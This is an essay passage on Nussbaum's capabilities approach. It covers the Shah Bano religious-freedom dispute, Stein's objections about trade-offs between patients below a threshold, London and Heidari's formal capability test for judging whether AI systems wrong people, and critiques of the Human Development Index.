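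Other parts of Muslim personal law are still in dispute. According to Hindustan Times' *Muslim inheritance challenge may hinge on Sabarimala verdict* (2026), the Court suggested in September that a challenge to women's smaller shares of inheritance should wait for a nine-judge ruling on religious freedom. Politicians also still use the 1986 Act to attack opponents. Hindustan Times' *PM Modi invokes Shah Bano case* (2026) reports that on 2 December the prime minister told Parliament that the Act showed the opposition Congress party's "anti-women" mindset.

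### Nussbaum's test

Nussbaum develops her answer from three Indian court cases and from American constitutional law. Kao, in *Feminism Embraces the Sewing Machine*, follows the argument closely. Nussbaum first rejects two easy solutions. Those she calls secular humanist feminists see little in religion except patriarchy and put other liberties ahead of religious liberty whenever the two conflict. Traditionalist feminists defer to the religion and overlook the women inside it who dissent.

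Nussbaum then applies the principle of each person as an end, under which the Board could not defend Khan by appealing to the unity of Indian Muslims. She adds a principle of moral constraint, under which the state may refuse to defer to a religion whose practices harm people in the areas that the central capabilities cover, whether or not those people belong to the religion.

Nussbaum borrows her legal rule from the US Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993. A government may not substantially burden a person's religious exercise, even through a law that applies to everyone, unless the burden serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way of serving it. Liberty Magazine's *Good Faith* traces the standard to a 1963 ruling in favour of Adell Sherbert, a Seventh-day Adventist whose employer fired her for refusing to work on Saturdays. Nussbaum thinks the ruling avoided the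 dilemma Antigone faces in Sophocles' play, where she must break either the king's law or her religious duty to bury her brother.

The standard gives believers a lot of freedom. For example, Nussbaum would let Hindus use marijuana during the spring festival of Holi, and she objects to a later US ruling that denied Native Americans an exemption for peyote, a drug they use in worship. But almost anything could be called a "compelling interest". *Veiled Threats* gives peace and safety as obvious examples and says there are others. In the 2000 chapter, Nussbaum ties the phrase to her list: securing a central capability for citizens always counts as a compelling interest. Laws against untouchability and sati, the burning of widows, therefore pass that part of the test, though a government must still show that no less restrictive law would work.

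### What the test implies for Shah Bano

Section 125 placed only a light burden on Khan's own religious practice. He said his religion allowed him to stop paying after iddat, but he did not claim that it forbade him to continue, so he could pay 179.20 rupees a month without breaking any religious duty. The Board could point to a heavier burden on Muslims as a community, since a secular court had overruled them on their own family law. Weighed against these burdens were Shah Bano's food and shelter, which fall under bodily health and are clearly a compelling interest.

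The harder question is whether there was a less restrictive way to protect her. Muslim organisations argued in 2001 that the 1986 Act provided one, because it prevented destitution through payments from relatives and the Wakf Board without penalising the husband. If those payments were reliable, a divorced woman would have food and the personal law would stay intact. The judges doubted that they were reliable and pictured her running "from pillar to post" after one relative and then another. A woman in that position would have little capability security, much like Vasanti while she depended on her brothers' loan.

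On the Board's reading, the Act would have been discriminatory even if the payments had been reliable, because it took away claims on former husbands from Muslim women alone. Nussbaum's list includes protection from discrimination on grounds of sex and religion. The Act might therefore be justified if the state's only interest is preventing hunger, but not if that interest includes equality.

The same requirement counts against parts of the 1985 judgment. The judges could have ordered Khan to pay without telling Muslims what the Quran meant or recommending that India replace their family law. Neither step increased Shah Bano's allowance, and if Kishwar is right, both made it easier for others to use her case against Muslims.

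### Specifying an entitlement or balancing it

If Khan has to pay, he loses something he thought his religion guaranteed him, and Shah Bano gains. Whether this is a trade-off depends on what religious freedom includes.

One answer is that the state is specifying religious freedom, which means working out in more detail what it covers. Freedom of movement does not include walking through a neighbour's kitchen, so a law against trespass takes away nothing anyone was owed. Similarly, religious freedom might cover worship, belief, teaching and much else without covering a power to leave a former wife destitute. Nussbaum's 2003 article supports this reading by describing the ten capabilities as general goals that each society specifies further. The reading also fits her reply to Sen that some freedoms are unjust in themselves, since nobody needs to weigh an unjust freedom against the claims of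 the people it harms.

The other answer is that Nussbaum is balancing religious freedom against women's claims. Kao uses that word for her approach, and *Respecting Citizens, Protecting Capabilities* (2003), a thesis from Virginia Tech, likewise reads her as saying that a balance must be struck. The wording of the legal test supports this reading, because whether a burden is "substantial" is a matter of degree. The order of the steps also supports it, because a judge first finds that a law burdens religion and only then asks whether the burden is justified. If religious freedom had never covered the practice, there would be no burden to justify.

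The specifying reading is more convincing in Shah Bano's case. Khan claimed a power over another person's livelihood, and an entitlement that belongs equally to everyone can hardly include that. Someone who insists that he did lose a little religious freedom should still reach the same verdict, since he could worship and live as a Muslim as before. At most he gave up some religious freedom above the threshold while Shah Bano was short of food and shelter, and on Stein's reading Nussbaum's theory requires that exchange.

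But specifying what a capability protects cannot remove every conflict. A Quaker whose religion forbids killing asks for no power over anyone else. If a country facing invasion drafted him because it could not otherwise survive, the state would have a compelling interest, but it would be perverse to say that freedom of conscience had never protected him. He would lose something he was owed, and the conflict would be tragic in Nussbaum's sense. Her legal test would permit the draft in the same terms as section 125, so a law can pass the test and still deprive someone of an entitlement.

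The same woman may also have both claims. Choudhury's *(Mis)appropriated Liberty* describes Muslim women in India as caught between loyalty to their communities and a desire for more freedom and equality within them. A reform that brings such a woman maintenance may also lead her neighbours to treat her as a traitor, and defining religious freedom more narrowly would not restore her place among them.

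Specifying entitlements also carries a risk, because a government that could redefine an entitlement whenever it became inconvenient would never have to admit a violation. It could close a hospital and claim that the right to health had never included surgery. To prevent this abuse, a specification has to apply to everyone and rest on reasons that the people who lose by it could also invoke. The rule that nobody may use religion to deprive another person of support meets both conditions, because it would protect Khan equally if he were the one in need.

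### Does the test favour the state?

Kao broadly accepts Nussbaum's procedure but thinks it lets governments judge what is authentically religious. When Christian churches in India opposed equal inheritance for daughters, Nussbaum suspected that they feared losing money, and she wrote that a church's ability to enrich itself lies outside the core of Christianity. Kao answers that people can debate the core of Christianity for ever, and that Nussbaum could have objected solely on the grounds of harm to women, without settling that debate. This is good advice for courts too, because a judge can accept a husband's account of what his religion permits and still order him to pay.

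Kao also worries that the principle of moral constraint stops religion from challenging the status quo. Part of the principle denies state protection to cults or religions that diverge "too far" from a society's shared moral understanding. In a slave-owning society, that could include a church that preached abolition. Nussbaum's best reply is to rely only on the other part, which concerns harm to people's central capabilities. An abolitionist church does no such harm and opposes a practice that plainly does.

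Another complaint is that Nussbaum's test is biased against believers, since any government that can name a central capability automatically has a compelling interest. But believers can also appeal to the list, and the requirement to use the least restrictive means limits what governments can do. Turkey used to bar women who wore headscarves from its universities, and a government could defend such a ban as a protection for women's equality. That would establish a compelling interest, but the ban should still fail the least-restrictive-means requirement, because it denies religious women their education and the state could instead punish anyone who forces a woman to cover her head.

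## Four patients and too little money: conflicts below the threshold

A court could settle Shah Bano's claim partly by deciding what religious freedom covers, but that method doesn't help when several people need and are entitled to the same thing and there isn't enough money for everyone. In Stein's example, four patients will die before the end of a normal lifespan, so they are all below the threshold for life, the first capability on Nussbaum's list. The available money can help A, or B, or C and D together. Stein gives only the number of years by which each patient falls short of a normal lifespan, so the ages below assume that a normal lifespan is 80 years.

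| Patient | Age at death without help | Age at death with help | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| C and D | 78 each | 80 each | 2 each |

A hospital that wants to add as many years of life as possible should help A, who would gain 20 years, compared with 5 for B and a total of 4 for C and D. If it wants to help whoever is worst off, it should choose B, who would die youngest. If it wants to bring as many people as possible up to the threshold, it should choose C and D, because A and B would fall short even with treatment. Stein objects that Nussbaum gives the hospital no reason to prefer any of these rules to the others.

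Nussbaum excludes some reasons for choosing one patient over another. The hospital may not favour A because A would pay more, or pass over B because B has come to terms with dying young. In *Women and Human Development*, she says that a "habituated preference" to go without something on her list does not count. Stein disagrees. He imagines two countries that oppress women equally, but in one the women have largely adapted, and he would first help the country where they are miserable. Nussbaum could often agree to help the miserable women first, since avoiding pain and living without crippling fear are on her list. But she would not think the other women had a weaker claim to the vote because they complained less.

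Stein finds only one explicit priority rule in Nussbaum, that the large items on the list matter more than their subsections. Nussbaum applies it to Sesha, a woman with a severe intellectual disability who may never be able to vote herself but could take part in politics in other ways. The rule doesn't help the hospital, because all four patients are claiming the same large item.

### Does incommensurability explain the missing rule?

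Nussbaum's view that different goods lack a common measure doesn't explain why she has no rule here, because the four patients all need years of life, which can be counted. She could say that health and free speech are incommensurable and still tell the hospital how to choose between 20 years for A and 5 for B.

Stein thinks incommensurability also fails to explain the ban on trade-offs, since the ban also applies to exchanges within a single capability. He further claims that the priority of the threshold makes all claims commensurable, but this confuses a ranking with a unit of measurement. A dictionary puts every word beginning with "a" before every word beginning with "b", but nobody could say how many later letters a first letter is worth. When two quantities can vary continuously and one has strict priority over the other, it is mathematically impossible to reproduce the ranking by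 giving each option a single number.

The differences between capabilities also matter more than Stein allows. Suppose a government scored each citizen from 0 to 100 on each of the ten capabilities and set a single threshold of 50 for the average. A woman with 80 on nine capabilities and 10 on affiliation would average 73 and pass. With ten separate thresholds of 50, she would fail on affiliation, and the state would owe her something. Stein concedes in a footnote that how we classify an interest may affect which side of a threshold it falls on.

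Non-substitution produces this result. Incommensurability is one reason to keep the thresholds separate, but the no-trade-off claim does not require it, just as the school examination did not. The claim depends on non-substitution to determine who is below a threshold, and on the priority of the threshold to determine what follows from being below it.

### Needs that absorb any amount of money

Stein's most serious objection concerns what he calls insatiable entitlements, which are claims that more money can always satisfy a little further but never fully. Some people will die young whatever anyone spends on them, but another doctor or research project might give them an extra week or slightly improve their chance of a cure. Stein quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who pointed out that there could easily be medical procedures that keep people barely alive at a cost that would impoverish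 everyone else.

With ordinary diminishing returns, the second million dollars spent on reducing infant mortality may save fewer lives than the first and still be the best use of the money. An insatiable entitlement is worse because it requires a government to keep spending long after the money has stopped doing much good.

Nussbaum's duty to move people closer to a threshold makes the difficulty worse. The duty is attractive because it gives A and B a claim to treatment even though neither can reach 80. Stein quotes her view that people who cannot have all the capabilities should have "as many of them, and as fully, as is possible". But every extra day brings B closer to 80, so the duty has no obvious stopping point.

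Nussbaum's best-known reply is that nations should set realistic thresholds. That works for schooling, where a government can promise ten years of free education instead of twenty, but not for life. A baby with an untreatable disease may live for a month, so a threshold that everyone could reach would have to be under a month, which would guarantee almost nothing to anyone else. Nussbaum could set lower thresholds for people with incurable conditions, but she rejects this approach for people with disabilities as "an easy way of getting off the hook". Stein adds that lowering a threshold whenever further help costs too much for what it achieves would be a roundabout way of maximising benefit.

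In 2011 Nussbaum limited who has equal entitlements, excluding people in a permanent vegetative state and infants born with anencephaly, who lack most of the brain. This removes some expensive claims, but not those of A and B, who are conscious people with plans.

A more promising reply is that governments owe people only the "social basis" of health, as Nussbaum sometimes says. A state might then owe B a good health service, clean water and some medical research, but not a normal lifespan. Stein answers that the social basis includes money, so the demand is still unlimited, and that capping it at a fixed level of spending would turn Nussbaum's theory into one about resources. A cap need not do that, because a health service can judge treatments by what they let patients do and be and still refuse one that costs a fortune and adds an hour of life. But it has to decide how much benefit justifies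 how much cost, and Nussbaum doesn't say. The objection therefore still holds, but only against capabilities such as life and health, where more spending can nearly always achieve a little more.

### Conflict in a rich and well-run country

If some needs can absorb unlimited money, people below a threshold will always be competing for it. Stein quotes Nussbaum's statement in *Frontiers of Justice* that, with a suitable list and thresholds, a conflict between capabilities is a sign that "society has gone wrong somewhere". Some conflicts in rich countries fit that description. Nussbaum's example is the choice many Americans face between leisure and a decent standard of living with health benefits, which leads them to work long hours at the expense of their families. Better labour laws could ease that conflict, but they couldn't cure B.

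Stein complained in 2009 that Nussbaum often seemed unaware that every country leaves some people below a threshold. That complaint is no longer fair, because Nussbaum says in *Aspiration and the Capabilities List* that no nation fully meets her list's demands. But she still calls them "difficult though not impossible to meet", and she stresses human failings, quoting B. R. Ambedkar, who told India's Constituent Assembly in 1948 that if the new constitution failed, the reason would be that "Man was vile". Patient B would die early even if everyone behaved well, so Stein is right that some conflict below the threshold is permanent, in rich countries as well as poor ones.

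This creates a difficulty for Nussbaum's view that every option in a tragic conflict wrongs someone. Suppose the hospital treats A, and B dies at 30 instead of 35. Nussbaum can say that treating A was the better choice and that B still has a claim. That is convincing if the government could have paid for both treatments by taxing yachts. It is less convincing if it has already raised all the money it reasonably can, because then the hospital would wrong somebody every day however well it chose, and nobody could say what ought to change. It would be better to call B's early death a wrong only if some feasible arrangement would have prevented it, and otherwise a misfortune. Nussbaum doesn't draw this distinction, but it would preserve her main reason for asking the tragic question, which is to find out what a society could do differently.

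### Is the hospital's choice a question of justice?

Nussbaum's remark that what to do next is "a purely practical question" is hard to defend. As Stein points out, much of medical ethics is about who should receive scarce organs and which research to fund, and the patients concerned are usually below any reasonable threshold of health. Nearly every public programme also uses money that could have helped someone else below a threshold. If such choices are never questions of justice, then justice cannot require a particular programme unless it pays for itself. Stein finds this ironic because Nussbaum criticises Rawls for treating the care of people with expensive medical needs as a practical question outside the basic problem of justice.

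Nussbaum may have meant only that a society with anyone below a threshold is not fully just, however sensibly it chooses whom to help. But the remark is stronger than that, and she doesn't stick to it. In 2011 she writes that some capabilities "may justly take priority" over others. If an order of priority can be just, it can also be unjust, as it would be if the hospital chose A because of her race. She could drop the remark without damaging the rest of her theory, but she would then have to explain what makes an order of priority just.

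### The last person below the threshold

The philosopher Peter Singer, whom Stein quotes, imagines a society in which only one person is below the threshold. Nussbaum's absolute priority appears to require this society to spend everything it has on that person before spending anything to make anyone else better off, which Singer calls absurd.

Stein works out what Nussbaum's principle would mean for taxes. If people could lose some of their property without falling below a threshold, the government would have to take it and spend it on anyone below, however little good it did. The government could stop only when higher taxes brought in less revenue. Rawls's principle takes redistribution no further than equal incomes, but under Nussbaum's, a patient on whom the state had already spent a fortune could still be entitled to more from people with modest incomes. Stein thinks these taxpayers would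 feel that the state was using them merely as a means.

Nussbaum could reply that the taxpayers keep an ample minimum of every capability, so the state is still treating them as ends. That is a fair answer about respect, but it doesn't show that the money is well spent. She could also say that no real government runs out of useful things to do for people below a threshold, so it would never have to spend a million dollars to give one patient an extra minute of life. But then her principle would avoid absurd results only as long as other people remained deprived. Singer's objection succeeds against absolute priority, but it is compatible with a very strong priority, which is closer to what Nussbaum had claimed in *The Costs of Tragedy*.

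### Rival rules for people below the threshold

The philosopher Richard Arneson, who is critical of theories of this kind, gives a precise version of the rule that favours C and D. Under this rule, bringing as many people as possible up to a good enough level of lifetime well-being takes strict priority over any gain that doesn't change the number who get there. *Haves and Have-Nots* (2023), a paper in economic theory, likewise describes a ranking that counts only the people who reach a given threshold.

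Maximizing the number of people who reach the threshold would lead to terrible decisions. If a treatment could let A live to 79 instead of 40, the rule would still prefer to take C from 78 to 80, because A would narrowly miss the threshold and C would reach it. It would also give Sesha nothing for any capability in which she could improve but never reach the threshold. Stein notes that one commentator seems to attribute the rule to Nussbaum, but Nussbaum never adopts it, and it conflicts with the duty she proposes to move people closer to the threshold.

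Stein prefers to maximise benefit and thinks that Nussbaum tacitly does the same. Nussbaum supports individual classroom assistants for disabled children in the United States, but asks for universal primary schooling in poor countries. According to Stein, this makes sense only if she has judged that money does more good in poor countries when it is spent differently, for instance on a teacher for thirty children instead of an assistant for one. But the teacher could also be favoured simply because more children are helped, or because education opens up many other capabilities, which is why Nussbaum wants to invest in it. Nussbaum also wants society to go on giving Sesha as many of the capabilities as possible, although Sesha's mother, the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, reports that one programme brought wonderful progress at first and very little after several years. Nussbaum's choices show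 that she cares how much good the money does, but not that she always wants to do the most good.

Maximising benefit is plausible when A would gain 20 years and B only 5. If A's gain fell to 6 years, maximising benefit would still mean saving A, and B would die at 30 so that A could live to 46 instead of 40. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to gains for people who are worse off, can choose A in the first case and B in the second. B's 5 years would outweigh A's 6 if each counted more than 1.2 times as much as one of A's, but they would outweigh A's 20 only if each counted more than four times as much.

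Stein points out that prioritarians rarely say how much extra weight to give benefits to the worse off, so they too have to balance by intuition. But they do say what they are balancing. Nussbaum rejects such balancing, but some trade-offs below the threshold are unavoidable and she has no rule for making them, so she can only rely on intuition.

Sen's approach can sometimes rank options without agreement on exact weights. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four people weigh literacy at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 as much as health. They can still all agree that one unit of literacy and two of health are better than two of literacy and one of health. The hospital could use the same method. If everyone thought that a year for B should count between one and three times as much as a year for A, they would all choose A in the original case, because B's 5 years would be worth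 at most 15 of A's. If some of them thought it should count five times as much, they would disagree, and the hospital would need a fair procedure to decide.

Nussbaum could accept this approach more easily than any of the fixed rules. It fits her view that we have a duty to help people who will never reach a threshold, and it doesn't require a complete ranking, which she also thinks is misguided. It would be harder to use across capabilities, where people may disagree about the weights by a factor of a hundred, but even a wide range of weights can rule out the worst choices.

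Wolff and De-Shalit would want to know how helping each patient would affect the rest of that patient's life. In *On Fertile Functionings* (2013), they defend the idea of a fertile functioning, one whose benefits spread to other parts of life. *Capabilitarian sufficiency*, an account of what it means for everyone to have enough, also stresses the practical links between capabilities. According to Nussbaum, Wolff and De-Shalit found in their work with new immigrants in Britain and Israel that security about the future was overwhelmingly important to people's ability to use all their other capabilities. A government might therefore put secure housing or legal status first.

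This advice is better suited to choosing programmes than to choosing patients. If C cares for a disabled husband, giving her two more years may do more good than giving them to a single man, but it would be troubling to let the single man die for that reason. His claim to treatment would then depend on how useful he was to other people, which is hard to reconcile with Nussbaum's principle that each person is an end.

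### Would more thresholds help?

Nussbaum is often classified as a sufficientarian, as Drydyk notes in *Healthy enough?* (2021). Sufficientarians hold that what matters most in justice is that everyone has enough, and some have recently tried to say more about conflicts like the hospital's. In *How Thresholds Matter* (2025), Axelsen and Shields distinguish the bounds of justice, which determine whose claims count as matters of justice, from its demands, which settle conflicts between those claims. Nussbaum's threshold is a good guide to the bounds, since it explains why all four patients have a claim and someone who wants a second holiday home does not, but it doesn't settle which of the four claims the hospital should meet.

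Liam Shields has also proposed that our reasons to benefit a person further change in strength, but don't disappear, once that person passes a threshold. *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift* (2017) calls this "very appealing" as an answer to critics who ask what justice requires once everyone has enough, though it also raises doubts about the idea. The idea would also help Nussbaum with Singer's case. Gains to people above the threshold would count for less than gains to people below it, but would still count, so a large enough benefit to everyone else could outweigh one more minute of life for the last patient.

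In *Multiple Threshold Sufficientarianism*, Nielsen (2025) adopts Shields's idea as part of a theory with several thresholds. He argues in a companion chapter, *Spheres, Capabilities, and Thresholds* (2025), that capabilities are the best thing for such a theory to distribute, and suggests eight spheres of them, where Nussbaum lists ten capabilities.

A separate threshold for each sphere wouldn't help the hospital, because all four patients are claiming years of life. The hospital could add a second, lower threshold for life and give priority to getting people over that one first. If the lower threshold were 50, the hospital would treat A, who would then live to 60, because B would die at 35 even with treatment. If it were 33, A would already be above it without help, and the hospital would treat B. The choice between them therefore depends on where the lower threshold is, and somebody still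 has to justify putting it there.

If Nussbaum accepted Shields's proposal, she would also have to explain why a large enough gain to other people can outweigh one patient's extra minute of life but not one citizen's vote. She could answer that letting everyone vote costs a known and fairly small amount, while keeping everyone alive for as long as possible could use up all of a country's money. The priority would then stay absolute for entitlements that a government can afford to secure fully, and be very strong but limited for those that could absorb any amount of money. Some capabilities would have to be divided between these two groups. For example, a state can give everyone equal legal protection against assault, but it can't put a police officer outside every door.

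## A formal test for AI systems: every threshold at once

Nussbaum has no general rule for choosing between people who are already below a threshold, but she holds that pushing someone below one is unjust, whatever anyone gains from it. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn this idea into a formal test for AI systems. They note that roughly half of the published frameworks for ethical AI don't mention benefiting anyone, and they try to define exactly when a system benefits a person and when it wrongs her. They offer the test as a shared vocabulary for engineers and ethicists and don't intend a computer to run it automatically.

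### From resources to options

One of their examples is an older woman who wants to read books of her own choice. Nine symbols describe her situation.

| Symbol | Meaning | The woman who wants to read |
|---|---|---|
| x | The resources she can use | Her money, her own books and those in nearby libraries |
| c | Her personal characteristics | Her eyesight and her ability to read English |
| s | The conditions of her society | Libraries, buses and norms about where women may go |
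| f | A way of using resources | Travelling to the library, borrowing a book and reading it |
| b | The functionings that result | Reading that book, along with everything else she does and is |
| Q | Her freedom: every b she could choose | A life with reading in it, a life with gardening instead, and so on |
| θ | The threshold for each central capability | Ten minimum levels, one for each item on Nussbaum's list |
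| r | A rule that scores any b on each central capability | How well a life with reading serves her health, her affiliation and the rest |
| Q* | Her real freedom: the options in Q that meet every threshold | The lives open to her that fall short on nothing |

The equation b = f(x; s, c) combines the first five symbols. The woman can choose what to do with her resources, but when she chooses, she cannot change conversion factors such as her eyesight or the bus timetable. If these get worse, she can no longer read the same books. London and Heidari take most of this notation from Sen and add s for social conditions. An AI system is usually a resource in the model, because she can buy or use it, but it may also change her characteristics or her society.

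The two sets then follow:

- Q = all b such that b = f(x; s, c) for some f and x available to her
- Q* = all b in Q such that r(b) is at least θ on every central capability

London and Heidari need Q* because almost anything can enlarge Q. A smart speaker gives the woman a new option, playing music without picking up her phone, but it may not affect any central capability or anything she cares much about. They call this kind of gain a weak benefit. Everyone is entitled to a Q* with at least one option in it, because people need these basic capabilities to form, pursue and revise a plan of life, whatever that plan is.

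### Condition 1: do not empty Q*

London and Heidari's first condition is that anyone who has at least one option in Q* before an interaction must still have at least one afterward. An interaction is anything another person or an AI system does that changes someone's resources, characteristics or social conditions. The person affected need not be a user, so the condition also protects a job applicant who doesn't know that a program has screened her application.

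Suppose an employer starts using an AI system to schedule a delivery driver's shifts. An analyst scores her from 0 to 10 on employment, health and play, with a threshold of 5 for each. Before the change, only one life is open to her, and it scores (6, 6, 6). Afterwards, the only one open to her scores (9, 7, 4), because she has more paid work and better health insurance but hardly any free time.

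Her total has risen from 18 to 20, and the geometric mean (the cube root of the product of her three scores) from 6 to about 6.3. But the system fails Condition 1, because her score for play is now below 5 and she has no other option. Under non-substitution and the threshold claim together, her extra points for employment and health cannot make up for the missing point for play.

The test also avoids a problem with adding scores, which is that the result can depend on the scales chosen. Suppose the analyst had scored play out of 100 and left the other scales alone. The driver would have gone from (6, 6, 60) to (9, 7, 40), and her total would have fallen from 72 to 56. Rescaling play this way doesn't affect whether the geometric mean rises or falls, but moving the scale's zero point can. If the analyst decided that a 3 for play should count as zero, the driver would go from (6, 6, 3) to (9,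 7, 1), and the geometric mean would fall from about 4.8 to 4.0. Condition 1 gives the same answer in each case, as long as the threshold moves with the scale, because it only compares each score with its own minimum and so doesn't require anyone to decide how much play is worth an hour's wages.

Producing the scores can still require difficult moral judgments. For example, a worker may freely accept an unfair offer that adds to her options, so it is hard to see how the offer could take her below a threshold. London and Heidari answer that the threshold for affiliation requires others to treat her as a moral equal, which includes dealing with her fairly. The analyst would therefore have to decide whether the driver's pay was fair before scoring her affiliation.

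If the driver could refuse the new system and keep her old shifts, she could still choose (6, 6, 6), so Q* would not be empty. Condition 1 is therefore much easier to meet when people can decline a tool than when an employer or a government imposes it. But the old option has to remain reliably available. London and Heidari warn that people who come to rely on a system for important functions are especially vulnerable to its faults, and a driver who could lose her old shifts at any time would have little capability security.

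Condition 1 is also weak because it would let a system take someone from (9, 9, 9) to (5, 5, 5). London and Heidari accept this, since the condition protects only a minimum. They think reducing someone's real freedom may be permissible if she stays above every threshold and gets something in return, but a system that passes Condition 1 can still wrong her in other ways.

London and Heidari also set thresholds differently from Nussbaum. Their thresholds vary with a person's characteristics but not with her society, whereas Nussbaum lets each nation choose the exact level and objects to lower thresholds for people with disabilities. London and Heidari vary them because someone with a profound disability may be unable to reach a minimum that other people can reach, and her Q* would then be empty whatever anyone did.

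But their formula has a loophole. Suppose a surgical robot injures a patient's brain so badly that her threshold for control over her environment falls. Her remaining options might meet the new threshold, in which case the robot would pass the test. The simplest fix is to judge the robot by the threshold that applied before the operation.

### Each threshold separately, but never both

Condition 1 requires a single option that meets all the thresholds. The Indian girl whose family needs her wages can be scored on just health and education, again with thresholds of 5. Working gives her (8, 4), and going to school gives her (4, 8).

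The girl can be healthy, because one of her options scores 8 for health, or educated, because the other scores 8 for education, but she cannot be both. Neither option reaches both thresholds, so Q contains two lives and Q* contains none. Nussbaum calls the girl's situation tragic, so the joint requirement is the right way to read her theory. An official who checked one capability at a time would miss the conflict, and so could a company that tested its product's effects on health and on education in two separate studies.

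The average of the two options is (6, 6), which would meet both thresholds, but the girl doesn't have that option unless someone creates it. Kerala's flexible school hours were an attempt to create it. The result also depends on how long a period the analyst looks at. If she worked one year and studied the next, she might meet both thresholds over the two years together but not in either year alone. London and Heidari say that the choice of time span is an ethical question, and they leave it open.

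### Respect for a person's own plan of life

Two people with similar characteristics have the same thresholds but may want very different lives. London and Heidari describe a writer who values long, quiet hours at a computer and another person who works only for the money and loves to camp and fish. Losing a nearby forest could ruin the second person's plans without taking either below a threshold.

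Their second entitlement is therefore the freedom to pursue any reasonable plan of life that respects the basic entitlements of others. For this they use another rule, v, which scores each option on the person's own goals and reflects her considered values, not her passing desires. An option is maximal if no other option open to her is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. Condition 2 says that for each maximal option a person had before an interaction, she must have an option afterwards that is at least as good for every goal.

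Suppose a woman has two goals, her career and her family, and two maximal options that score (8, 5) and (5, 8). A new system at work replaces the first with (10, 4) and leaves the second unchanged. The system fails Condition 2 because she no longer has any option with at least 8 for her career and 5 for her family. It fails even if she would always have chosen (5, 8), since London and Heidari think she should be the one to choose among her maximal options.

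Many AI researchers would have given each option a single utility score and checked whether the best available score had gone up. London and Heidari object that this assumes both that every part of a life can be placed on one scale and that there is nothing wrong in itself with making someone trade one part for another. Some followers of Kant think that respect for persons forbids treating certain interests as tradable. With the model's separate scores, neither (8, 5) nor (5, 8) is better than the other, and the woman does not have to say how much better her career would have to be to make up for a worse family life. Someone whose values do fit on one scale can still use the model with a single goal.

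Condition 2 restricts trade-offs even when someone is far above every threshold, a case on which Nussbaum takes no position. It may restrict too many. If online bookselling closes the only good bookshop in town, a customer whose plans centred on browsing there has lost a maximal option, but few people would say that the website had wronged him. The formula also leaves out the requirement to respect other people's entitlements, so a filter that blocked fraudulent calls would fail Condition 2 because of its effect on the fraudster. London and Heidari plainly don't mean that, but the condition works only if a reader adds the missing requirement. Condition 1 is closer to Nussbaum's theory and easier to defend.

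### The Human Development Index

The best-known measure based on the capabilities approach, the Human Development Index (HDI), combines different goods into one number. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) define the HDI as the geometric mean of three indices between 0 and 1, which measure a country's life expectancy, schooling and income. A life expectancy of 20 years counts as 0 and one of 85 years as 1. The income index uses a logarithmic scale from 100 to 75,000 dollars per person, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

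Benin's figures for 2023 were 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives an HDI of 0.515.

Until 2010 UNDP used the ordinary average, under which a loss on one index could always be made up by an equal gain on another. Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, defended the change to a geometric mean as head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office. With a geometric mean, the less a country has of something, the more it benefits from an improvement in it. This makes substitution harder but still allows it. On the current formula, if life expectancy in Benin fell by a year, about 360 dollars more income per person would leave its HDI unchanged. No gain can make up for an index of zero, but UNDP sets the zeros at a life expectancy of 20 years and no schooling, far below anything Nussbaum would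 accept as a threshold.

Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, found that the 2010 HDI formula valued an extra year of life expectancy at 51 cents of annual income per person in Zimbabwe and at about 9,000 dollars in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents and shortened the average life by a year would have raised its HDI. This is because the formula uses a geometric mean, which responds to the percentage change in each index. Zimbabwe's income was so close to the bottom of the scale that a few cents raised its income index by a large percentage.

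Rodríguez had answered an earlier version of this criticism. He argued that the HDI measures capabilities, not welfare, so it shouldn't be read as putting a value on life. In his view, the huge differences between countries showed only that extra income does very little for capabilities in rich ones. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez could hardly dismiss the index's trade-offs as irrelevant while praising the new formula for changing them.

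Ravallion is right about this, and for anyone who accepts Nussbaum's theory, Rodríguez's defence makes matters worse. If the HDI measures capabilities, it allows a gain in one capability to make up for a loss in another, which is what Nussbaum objects to. Ravallion's remedy would not satisfy her either. He prefers Satya Chakravarty's index, but Zambrano's *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* (2017) finds that its trade-offs are more sensible than the HDI's but its rankings of countries are less so. Fleurbaey's *On Human Development Indicators* (2019) defends making income, health and education partly complementary, because balanced development matters to individuals as well as to societies. All these writers are looking for better rates of exchange, while Nussbaum denies that any rate is acceptable when someone falls below a threshold.

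The HDI also combines the schooling of different people. UNDP takes a plain average of the years of schooling that adults have had (3.2 in Benin) and the years that children can expect (10.4). It reasons that many developing countries have poorly educated adults but are eager to enrol every child. This sensibly recognises a government's progress, but a child's place at school doesn't educate an adult who never had one.

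UNDP publishes a second version of the index that marks a country down for inequality. In 2023 this reduced Nepal's score from 0.622 to 0.437. But the adjustment measures inequality in health, schooling and income separately, so it doesn't show whether the same people lose out on all three. Suppose two villages have two residents each. In the first, one resident scores 8 for both health and education and the other scores 4 for both. In the second, one scores 8 for health and 4 for education, and the other scores 4 for health and 8 for education. The adjustment treats the villages alike because each has one 8 and one 4 on each measure. But if the threshold for each measure is 5, one person in the first village meets both thresholds and nobody in the second does. UNDP acknowledges this problem, but fixing it would require surveys that record all three for each person, which many countries don't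 have.

The HDI is still useful for comparing countries. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) found that the global index rose by only 0.001 in 2025, the slowest progress on record outside the pandemic, and a list of thresholds would not have shown this slowdown as clearly. But a similar index would be a bad way to approve AI systems, because it would have counted the delivery driver's move from (6, 6, 6) to (9, 7, 4) as an improvement.

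### AI and the number of choices

UNDP's discussion of AI is closer to London and Heidari than its index is. The *Human Development Report 2025: A matter of choice* argues that development depends less on what AI can do than on how people use their imagination to reshape economies around it. It describes the choices that people "have and can realize" as essential to human development, which is nearly a definition of capability. It also recognises that AI can enhance or subvert human agency.

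London and Heidari's model shows why the number of choices is a poor guide to whether AI has given someone more freedom. The driver's scheduling system might offer her 200 shift patterns instead of one. Her Q would be far larger, but if every pattern left her with less than 5 for play, her Q* would be empty. UNDP would need to ask what those patterns allowed her to do.

### People who start below a threshold

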